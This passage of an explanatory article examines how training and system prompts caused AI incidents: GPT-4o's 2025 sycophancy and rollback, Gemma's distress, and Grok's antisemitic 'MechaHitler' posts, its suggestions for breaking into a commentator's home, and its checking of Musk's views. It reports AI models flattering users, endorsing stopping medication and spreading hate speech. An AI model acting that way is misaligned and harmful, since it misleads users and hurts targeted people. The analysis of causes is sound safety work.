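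An investigator could easily have reached the opposite conclusion from another of the researchers' attempts. When they trained Gemma simply to imitate 650 calm replies, its distress did not decrease. Training it on a different set of calm replies made the distress slightly worse, perhaps because Gemma learned to write longer replies, which left more room for emotional language.

When the researchers started the DPO-corrected model partway through an extremely distressed reply, 38 percent of its continuations still showed high frustration. No model in this test recovered consistently, so the failure to recover may have been a capability limit.

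### How far the result applies to Gemini

*Gemma Needs Help* traces Gemma's distress to post-training, but not to any particular data or reward signal, because Google has not released those details. In the comments on the paper's forum version, one reader guessed that Google trains its models so hard to please users that they become distressed when they cannot. Another pointed out that Bing's chatbot did the opposite, insisting that the user was wrong. When asked what Google was doing to cause the distress, the researchers replied that this would be hard to establish without access to the training.

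The evidence is weaker for Gemini. Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, and their models react similarly to rejection, so a similar fault in post-training is the most likely explanation for Gemini's self-abuse. But Gemini's weights are not public, so the researchers could not examine its base model or try the corrective training on it. They also tested it in ordinary chats, whereas the best-known outbursts came from programming sessions, where failing code, rather than a user's criticism, may have triggered them. All three researchers had ties to Anthropic, a competitor of Google, although anyone with enough computing power can repeat the Gemma experiments.

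In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (2026), Dhoot and Shah ran the rejection test on Gemma 4. Its replies also became more frustrated as the rejections continued, but they stayed far less frustrated than Gemma 3's. When Dhoot and Shah replaced each model's first six replies with more frustrated versions, Gemma 3 continued in the same tone, while Gemma 4 quickly became calmer. They found no clear reason for the improvement. Google may have corrected the fault deliberately, or another change to the model may have removed it by accident.

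## ChatGPT's flattery after the April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and ChatGPT began to praise almost anything its users wrote. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. OpenAI blamed its own training. When Gemini insulted itself a few months later, Google did not say whether training was the cause.

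### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, chief executive Sam Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users soon posted screenshots of extravagant praise. ChatGPT called a joke business selling "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it (VentureBeat, 2025). Other replies were more dangerous, including one in which the chatbot appeared to be proud of a user for coming off medication (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025).

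By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post published on April 29, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A longer post on May 2 gave a more complicated explanation.

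### How an extra reward can change which answer wins

According to the May 2 post, OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers and had probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

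An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal, a question one real user mockingly asked ChatGPT. In training, the model writes two answers, a candid one expressing doubt that anyone would pay for soggy cereal and a flattering one calling the idea brilliant. The training program scores both answers on each reward signal, multiplies each score by that signal's weight, and adds up the results for each answer.

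| Reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal (weight 1) | 8 | 5 |
| User ratings (weight 0.5) | 4 | 8 |
| Use of memory (weight 0.5) | 5 | 8 |
| **Total, primary signal only** | **8** | 5 |
| **Total, primary signal and ratings** | **10** | 9 |
| **Total, primary signal and memory** | **10.5** | 9 |
| **Total, all three** | 12.5 | **13** |

The candid answer still wins when the developer adds either new signal alone, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would approve both. With both added, the flattering answer wins, even though the primary signal has the same weight and favors the candid answer as strongly as before. OpenAI did not say that the memory change worked through a reward signal. In the example, the memory change stands for any second change that favors flattery.

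Training can turn a half-point lead in reward into a large change in behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses an idealized model of training in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's total reward and β is how strongly training favors high rewards. If a model starts out giving the flattering answer 20 percent of the time, a half-point lead raises that to 65 percent when β is 4 and 97 percent when β is 10.

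### What the rollback can and cannot prove

The rollback tested the effect of the update as a whole. The extreme flattery appeared with the new version, and OpenAI reported more balanced answers after restoring the old one, so some difference between the two versions very probably contributed to the flattery. A capability limit is an unlikely explanation because the earlier version of the same model flattered people less.

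A rollback removes every change in an update at once, so it cannot show which of them contributed to the flattery. To find out, OpenAI would have had to run an ablation, retraining the model without one of the changes and measuring the flattery again. OpenAI later traced the source of a verbal habit in its GPT-5 models, but for the April update it published no ablation, no reward weights and no count of flattering replies. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part".

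Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, give a more definite account. They report that teams met on Monday, April 28, examined the components of the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The reporters do not explain how the teams established this. OpenAI publicly blamed short-term feedback the next day. That left little time to retrain and test a model, so the teams may have reasoned mostly from what they knew about how the update was made.

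The newspaper's explanation, which blames one change, and OpenAI's, which blames a combination, could both be right. In the cereal example, halving the weight of the ratings is enough to make the candid answer win again, by 11.5 to 11. Leaving out the memory signal is also enough. Two engineers who each tried only one of these repairs, and not the same one, would therefore blame different causes.

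OpenAI's two posts also differ on whether it was using the ratings for the first time. In the April 29 post, OpenAI says it already used them to teach its models, while in the May 2 post it describes them as an additional signal that the update introduced. Willison (2025) was surprised that their use seemed to be new, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used them earlier in some other way, but if they had already served as a reward, the update must have changed how much they counted.

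The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. On April 22, two days before the rollout began, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported complaints that a March 27 update had made ChatGPT too eager to please. Altman wrote on April 27 that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made it too sycophantic, which includes more than the April update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI nevertheless went back to the March version because an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. They describe ChatGPT as a yes-man for some users throughout that spring and summer.

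The rollback therefore tested only the effect of what the April update had added. Whatever caused the March version to flatter people was still in ChatGPT after the rollback, and OpenAI's explanation of the April update does not cover it.

### The system prompt theory

For a few days, many outsiders thought the cause was configuration. After the emergency fix, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote on X that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" (a system message is a system prompt) and had found a remedy. Willison (2025) compared the prompts from before and after the fix, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted. The earlier prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", while the later one included instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

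The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge concluded that the comparison showed exactly what OpenAI had changed to bring ChatGPT back to normal. On April 30, Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had not confirmed this but decided to believe it "in the absence of a denial". OpenAI later denied that the phrase about the user's vibe had caused the flattery, and other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

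The comparison could not have identified the cause, because both prompts date from after the rollout. It shows what OpenAI did to stop the flattery, but an instruction can suppress a habit even if training caused it. Comparing the prompts of April 23 and April 26 would have been more useful. If both contained the line about the user's vibe, adding that line cannot have caused the change, although the retrained model may have followed it more closely than the old one did. The emergency fix also came less than a day before the rollback began, so a user who noticed less flattery on Tuesday could not tell which of the two had helped.

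McLaughlin's remark blaming the system message in general remains hard to explain. The denial that Willison reports concerned only one phrase. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists the remark beside OpenAI's training explanation without reconciling them. It adds that by the end of July OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not helped anyone outside the company verify them.

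Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, told Reddit users that system prompts were too blunt a tool to reliably teach a model something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully. This was mainly a reason to prefer training as the remedy, and is weak evidence about the cause. OpenAI's actions are better evidence that the prompt was not the main problem. If it had been, correcting it on Sunday night would have been enough, and the company would have had little reason to replace the model for 500 million weekly users.

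### Why OpenAI's checks missed the flattery

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It had no such test for sycophancy, although it had discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

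OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the replies of the new version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back each day. But the test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and usage. If people rate flattering replies more highly, a more flattering model will score better, so the bias that may have distorted the training would also have inflated the test results.

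OpenAI wrote in its May 2 post that some expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this account is right, OpenAI understated in its post what its testers had found. OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

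### Whether ratings teach a model to flatter

A Meta study comes closest to the missing ablation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight of one reward, which predicted whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

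| Weight of the heart reward | Heart reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model's tone became more cheerful as the weight rose. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in several replies in a row, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. These results support OpenAI's claims that a reward based on users' reactions can weaken the effect of other rewards even if the other rewards' weights stay the same, and that a test on live users can look like a success while the model gets less helpful.

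The experiment did not measure whether the model praised bad ideas or agreed with false claims. The versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, but OpenAI's testers complained that HH was too eager to keep talking. A reward for hearts alone would probably not have produced HH.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by another Meta team, describes the training of chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team judged predicted thumbs-up ratings unsuitable as a direct reward, partly because users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common. The team says this reproduces ChatGPT's sycophancy problem, but the comparison is loose, because wishing someone good night is very different from praising a terrible business plan.

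Another of their experiments suggests that a model can pick up a habit even when the reward model cannot favor it. They removed all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emoji still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model being trained was copying the style of the earlier conversation in its prompts. OpenAI has not said what its "fresher data" contained. If it included conversations with the March version, the April version could have learned some of its flattery from them, whatever effect the ratings had.

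Most other research concerns preference data, in which people choose between two answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three such datasets and found a weaker pattern. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

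Shapira and colleagues tested what reward models learn from people's preferences. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and for each one had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually correct. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies to choose from. On the other questions, it made sycophancy less common.

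Thumbs ratings may favor answers that agree with the user more than ordinary preference data does. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to like an answer that shares it. ChatGPT's users rate replies to their own questions, whereas a hired rater can judge a conversation between a model and someone else.

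Zehr (2026) disputes in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. Zehr ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each major stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and sample answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

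This conflicts less with OpenAI's account than it may seem to. If the primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, the tendency must already have existed, and the ratings needed only to strengthen it. Zehr's models also weren't trained on ChatGPT users' ratings. Still, an average rise of 4.2 points seems small for a change that users noticed within days, so ordinary preference training is unlikely to explain the whole episode.

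Larger changes are possible when developers redo post-training. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared two Llama models from Meta that share the same pretrained weights, and found that the one with newer post-training agreed sycophantically about a tenth as often. In a second pair, built on a model from the French company Mistral, new post-training made sycophancy 3.6 times as strong. A swing like the one in April 2025 could therefore plausibly happen without any change in pretraining. But the Llama comparison treats all of Meta's new post-training as one change, so it cannot show which part of it was responsible. OpenAI's rollback has the same limitation.

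## Grok's posts of May and July 2025

In May 2025, two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up South African politics in conversations about baseball. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed a change to the system prompt. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler over a period of 16 hours, and xAI again blamed instructions. Instructions very probably did trigger both episodes, but it is much harder to explain why the July instructions to be blunt and engaging would lead a chatbot to praise Hitler.

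### The "white genocide" replies of May

Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag @grok in a post, and the chatbot replies publicly. On May 14, 2025, it brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in many of its replies, whatever the user had asked. Musk had made clear that he thought more people should talk about the subject.

xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. According to DiResta, in *We're All Trying to Find the Guy Who Did This*, the company said the change had bypassed its code review, but did not say who was responsible. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* mentions that the hour made many people suspect Musk, though the time of a change is poor evidence of who made it.

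Something similar had happened in February, when X users discovered that the system prompt was stopping Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

The speed of the change in May supports xAI's explanation. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, said in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide?* that it is hard to make a model spread one person's ideology quickly, but that a company could try to force it through the system prompt. An instruction there would also explain why Grok raised the topic in answers to unrelated questions, but this symptom alone does not prove there was one, because a change inside the model can produce a similar effect. Platformer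 compared the episode to Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic strengthened one feature inside a model until it mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge even in unrelated answers.

Grok told some users that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. That fits xAI's account, but a chatbot can make up such instructions, and xAI did not release the altered prompt for comparison. Outsiders could confirm that the replies started suddenly and soon stopped, but not what the altered prompt contained or who changed it.

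xAI then published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and promised to monitor Grok around the clock. One of the published prompts told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and did not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", according to a report from The Verge that techyes carries. Readers still had to trust xAI that the published prompt was the one Grok was running. In July it was not.

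### Sixteen hours in July

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Most of the times given below come from xAI's statement, which *Groks instructies* reprints, and from 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, which reconstructs the episode.

| 2025, Pacific time | What happened |
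|---|---|
| July 4 | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| July 5–6 | Grok tells users that Jewish executives are behind "subversive" themes in Hollywood films |
| July 6 | xAI adds a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they are well substantiated |
| July 7, about 11 PM | A code update adds a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt on X |
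| July 8, morning | Grok posts obscenities, antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and xAI starts to investigate |
| July 8, 3:13 PM | xAI disables Grok's text replies on X; it deletes the "politically incorrect" line the same day |
| July 9 | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts"; xAI launches a new model, Grok 4 |
| July 12 | xAI apologizes and blames the old instructions; Musk blames "garbage" in the foundation model |
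| July 15 | xAI restores an earlier prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers |

The best-known posts began with a troll post around 8 AM on July 8, in which an account using the name Cindy Steinberg and a stolen photo seemed to celebrate the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. Grok called her a radical leftist and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say". When someone asked what it meant, Grok said that Steinberg was an Ashkenazi Jewish name and that people with such names often pushed "extreme leftist hate". Another user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question."

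Other users joined in to see what else Grok would post. Grok began calling itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game Wolfenstein 3D, and denied the Holocaust. It also wrote violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, and suggested how to break into his home. Stancil later said he had seen hundreds of Grok's posts about him.

Grok's behavior was inconsistent even that day. After praising Hitler, it called him a genocidal monster in reply to a follow-up question. It refused to write about Stancil until users phrased the request as a hypothetical. Grok was capable of better answers, so a capability limit does not explain the posts.

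Some of the screenshots may also be misleading. In *No, Grok, No* (July 9, 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz warns that a message to Grok can contain instructions invisible to other readers, so a reply that looks spontaneous may not be. People also shared the worst replies they could find. Neither hidden instructions nor selective sharing explains why such replies had suddenly become so easy to get.

### The instructions xAI blamed

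xAI traced the posts to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", and called this "independent of the underlying language model". The update had added eleven deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired. Several were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and giving no links. Others told Grok that it was "maximally based", internet slang for holding unfashionable opinions without apology, and repeated the words about being "extremely skeptical" that xAI had published in May.

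According to the statement, xAI's engineers tested Grok with parts of these instructions removed and found three that caused the trouble:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

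xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put being engaging above its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings users had expressed in a thread, including hate speech. After deleting the instructions, engineers replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the worst replies, and the company reported that this confirmed the fix.

These are counterfactual tests, which is more than Microsoft reported for Bing or Google reported for Gemini. But xAI gave no numbers for how often Grok praised Hitler with all eleven instructions, with ten of them, or with none.

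Some evidence from outside the company supports the date of the update. 11 PM in California is 8 AM in Poland, and Polish users began getting obscene replies about their politicians that same morning. The day before, Grok had answered similar questions neutrally. Mowshowitz also noted that, by all reports, the public @grok account had gone wrong but the private version of Grok had not. If both ran the same weights, the weights alone cannot have caused the posts.

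The published prompts were less help to investigators. Before xAI's statement, many people blamed the "politically incorrect" line because they could see that xAI had added and then removed it. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line xAI later blamed, about offending politically correct people, had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating them by hand, and Willison wanted it to publish each new prompt automatically. Some later reports treat the two lines as one.

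The published line cannot have caused the July 8 posts by itself. It was in effect for about a day before the update, and users got nothing like those posts. On July 15, xAI also brought back a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers, and no comparable wave of posts followed that month. The line may still have contributed, because Grok's prompt on July 8 contained both the line and the old instructions. xAI did not mention the line in its statement.

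### What had already changed that weekend

xAI's explanation covers 16 hours, but Grok had begun to answer differently before them. On Saturday, July 5, it told a user that "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity" ruin films for people who notice them, according to Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025). Another user asked which group was responsible, and Grok named Jewish executives. Amin (2025), in *Did You Try 'Improved' Grok?*, reported this on what was still Sunday evening in California, about 27 hours before the update that xAI blamed.

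These replies were milder than Tuesday's, and Grok presented some of them as the views of critics. But they were a clear change from June, when, as eWeek noted, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic. On the same weekend as these replies, Grok also answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if Musk were writing. xAI has not explained any of the weekend's replies.

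Grok may have been relying more on dubious sources. When it wrote that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", it cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that users blamed the new instructions, but someone in the original thread had objected that the published prompts had not changed, and suspected the material Grok was retrieving. Wyatt Walls, another user who tracked the prompts, noticed that about two days before the worst posts, xAI had removed warnings to be careful with X posts and search results. Without those warnings, Grok would have been more likely to treat a stranger's post as fact.

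Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had released a new model early. 80,000 Hours found "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly deployed a reasoning model over the weekend and that this model wrote the MechaHitler posts. xAI launched Grok 4, a reasoning model, on the evening of July 9. If Ringer was right, the contrast between the public and private versions of Grok is much weaker evidence, because the two may have had different weights.

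xAI could have settled this by naming the model behind @grok on July 5 and July 8, but its statement refers only to "the underlying language model". Nor did the launch of Grok 4 provide an answer. xAI released it without a system card, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported, and published its test results only in August.

Others thought that xAI had retrained Grok to be less "woke". The company did want this. CBS News describes onboarding documents with instructions for the people who rate Grok's answers to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". In its first statement on July 8, the Grok account also promised to "update the model where training could be improved". But nobody outside xAI has shown that new training took effect that weekend.

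### A test of the published prompts

The New York Times tested how much Grok's system prompts affected its answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions under the system prompts that xAI had published since May and compared the answers.

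When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" when it had the May 16 prompt. With the July 6 prompt, which included the "politically incorrect" line, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents".

By July 11, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok sold to businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions, gave more neutral answers, similar to ChatGPT's or Gemini's.

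If the reporters ran every prompt on the same version of the model, they changed only the configuration, and their results would show that a few lines of a prompt can noticeably shift Grok's politics. The results also show that the effects of such lines are unpredictable, since many answers moved in a direction that Musk presumably did not want.

The test is weak evidence about the Hitler posts, however. It used published prompts, so it did not include the instructions that xAI blamed. Its questions came from an opinion survey, whereas Grok's worst replies came in angry threads full of other people's posts. The Decoder links the "politically incorrect" line to the Hitler posts, but it does not report that any prompt made Grok praise Hitler in the newspaper's test. The model available through the API may also have differed from the one running on X.

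Outsiders have had the old instructions since July 12. They could add them to the published prompt, give Grok the Steinberg thread a hundred times and count the antisemitic replies, then repeat the test with Claude or Gemini. If those models were rude but not antisemitic, Grok's training would have to be part of the explanation. xAI described replaying the threads only with Grok.

Mowshowitz was "very confident" that the "politically incorrect" line would not have had such an effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He based this on experience with those models rather than an experiment, and he wrote it before anyone outside xAI knew about the other instructions.

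### Why Hitler and not just bluntness

None of the eleven instructions mentions Jews, Hitler or race. A model following them could have bluntly told "Cindy Steinberg" that her post was cruel. Something besides the instructions must have contributed to Grok bringing up Hitler.

Users helped elicit some of the posts. xAI's explanation fits the question about a 20th-century figure, because the person asking probably had a particular answer in mind and Grok was supposed to match the mood of the thread. Some users had long wanted a Nazi chatbot. The account that introduced the name MechaHitler had posted years earlier about bringing back Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot.

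Copying the tone of a thread is a weaker explanation for the remark about Steinberg's surname. Her post attacked white people, so a reply that matched its tone would have attacked them too. Grok may have picked up "every damn time" from angry users in the same thread, but nothing in its instructions told it to match their tone rather than hers. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references.

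The instructions also describe a character, and the model had to fill in what they left out. The essay *Alignment fine-tuning is character writing* gives a harmless example, in which a model was given a 300-word description of a fictional woman that mentioned she was half French. When asked to answer as she would, the model started talking about wine and cheese in its first reply.

xAI's instructions describe someone "maximally based" who distrusts the mainstream media, likes to offend the politically correct and writes like an ordinary person on X. People who fit that description have written a great deal of the internet, and some of them post "every damn time" under Jewish names. A model that has learned these associations could supply the antisemitism in the same way that the other model supplied the cheese. This would explain why Grok did not become rude in some general way, but used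 the catchphrases of a particular online crowd.

Developers train chatbots to be kind and truthful and to avoid bigotry, and critics call the result "woke". Andreas Schou, quoted in *How Did Elon Musk Turn Grok Into MechaHitler?* (jmason, 2025), argues that training a model to be the opposite brings out everything associated in language with being antisocial, including cruelty, dishonesty and Nazism. On this view, xAI could not have made Grok anti-woke without also bringing it closer to Hitler.

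The New York Times test is evidence against the strong version of this claim. xAI's prompts moved many of Grok's answers on government and the economy to the right, apparently without making it a Nazi. So the model can express conservative opinions without praising Hitler. The old instructions called for a narrower character, a provocateur who enjoys giving offense, and that character is probably much more like the people who praise Hitler online than a conservative is.

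The AI researcher known as roon also thought the problem was avoidable. In roon's view, a prompt that conflicts with a model's deeply learned habits makes the model inconsistent. To change its politics properly, a developer would need thousands of tasteful example answers to touchy questions, which would take far longer than editing a prompt.

Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, pointed to pretraining as a possible source of the material. He told Engadget that a model trained on hateful posts can imitate "the worst offenders on the internet". xAI trains Grok on posts from X, where moderation has become looser under Musk. Messing was not sure that the looser moderation mattered, since outsiders do not know what the training data contains. A gradual change in the data also could not explain why Grok got so much worse overnight. Other companies'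 models were trained on plenty of Nazi propaganda too, so pretraining explains the source of Grok's phrases better than it explains why Grok used them.

Post-training should have stopped Grok from using Nazi rhetoric. Messing would have expected xAI to train hatred out of the model, or at least to run a second program to block hateful replies. If a line in the prompt was all that had kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he said, that was like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. His remark concerned the published line, but it applies equally to the old instructions. A model with thorough post-training could take "not afraid to offend" as permission to be rude and still refuse to recommend Hitler. xAI did not announce until July 8 that it would "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", so it probably had no effective filter before then.

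A more alarming theory is that xAI's training had damaged Grok's character in general. Researchers had reported earlier in 2025 that a model they trained to write insecure code became sometimes malicious on unrelated subjects too, an effect they called emergent misalignment. One commentator joked that xAI must have trained Grok on insecure code, but suggested more seriously that the company had tried to extract an ideology from the X users whom Musk follows. The Listener also linked the experiment to Grok, and Mowshowitz guessed that such an effect had played at least some part.

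If training had made Grok generally malicious, it should also have behaved that way in private chats and continued after xAI deleted the instructions. It did neither, which counts against this theory. But training might have done damage too slight to notice without those instructions. The private chats are also not a fair comparison if the public account was running a different model.

Grok's own posts may have made the problem worse as the day went on, just as Gemma's despairing answers led to more of them. Grok can also search X for current posts, and 80,000 Hours speculates that it may have found screenshots of its praise for Hitler there and used them as a guide to how it should sound.

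The most likely explanation therefore combines configuration and training. The July 7 update changed Grok's instructions, and users baited it. In training, the model had learned to associate "based" and "not afraid to offend" with antisemitism, and its training did not stop it from acting on those associations. xAI's account of what changed is credible, but it omits the role of training in making the change so damaging.

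### Musk's explanations

In his first explanation, on July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This roughly matches xAI's finding that the old instructions made Grok copy the users around it, although Musk did not say where the compliance came from. Messing thought Musk had a point, since it is hard to protect a model against every manipulation, but doubted that this explained all of the pro-Nazi replies. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports that Musk also blamed a "system prompt regression", a phrase that summarizes xAI's later explanation.

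On July 12, a few hours after Grok returned to X, Musk wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler. He said he had spent several hours trying to do so with the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model, the pretrained model Grok is built on. He promised that xAI would choose the training data for its next foundation model much more carefully.

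On the same day, xAI said the cause was independent of the language model and Musk complained about the language model. These statements are consistent if they were about different problems. xAI was describing the update, which was separate from the model's weights. Deleting the old instructions may well have stopped the praise for Hitler, but it would also have brought back a Grok that Musk considered too left-wing. He seems to have spent those hours looking for a prompt that would move Grok to the right without making it praise Hitler again.

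Even on this reading, Musk conceded a problem with the model that xAI's statement leaves out. If he could not find wording that avoided both results, the model must have been prone to both, and deleting eleven instructions would not have changed that. xAI's phrase "independent of the underlying language model" accurately describes the update but is misleading about the incident as a whole.

Musk's diagnosis may also be too narrow. He blamed garbage from the internet, which puts the fault in pretraining. Other developers start with much of the same text and correct for it in post-training, a stage xAI fully controls. Carefully chosen data might help, but according to the article that quotes Schou, a model trained only on approved text would be very expensive and probably weaker, because there is so much less approved text.

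### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

The day after Grok 4's launch, users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. AFP reported that when someone asked Grok for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it reviewed Musk's posts first. On the New York mayoral election, it reviewed the polls and then Musk's posts, and noted that one candidate's proposals might conflict with "Elon's vision". In AFP's own tests, Grok looked up Musk's views only for certain questions. When asked, Grok denied having instructions to consult Musk.

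Many people assumed that xAI had ordered Grok to search for Musk's views. SFist's *The Grok Chatbot Is Apparently Programmed to Check for Elon Musk's Opinions* (2025) reports that Tim Kellogg, an AI engineer, thought this behavior was "baked into the core of Grok", unlike the earlier incidents, which had come from changes to the system prompt. Willison suggested that Grok had inferred its opinions from its ownership, since it had learned in training that xAI made it and that Musk owned xAI. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, produced a longer answer with a range of sources.

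xAI's explanation of July 15, which Willison (2025) quoted, was close to Willison's. Asked what it thinks, the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, but that as Grok 4 it should find out what xAI or Musk has said. That makes it mainly a training cause, with a search tool that let the model act on its reasoning. xAI nevertheless responded with a new line in the system prompt, which required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

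The same announcement also explained why Grok 4 replied "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. It had no surname, so it searched the internet and found jokes about the previous week's incident.

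## The creature metaphors in OpenAI's GPT-5 models, 2025 to 2026

xAI named the instructions that set Grok off but left out what training had contributed. OpenAI gave a much fuller account of a harmless habit that came from training. From late 2025, its GPT-5 models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. One model, for example, called a fault in a program "a little perf gremlin". On April 29, 2026, OpenAI, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), traced the habit to a reward signal for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

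### Counting the goblins

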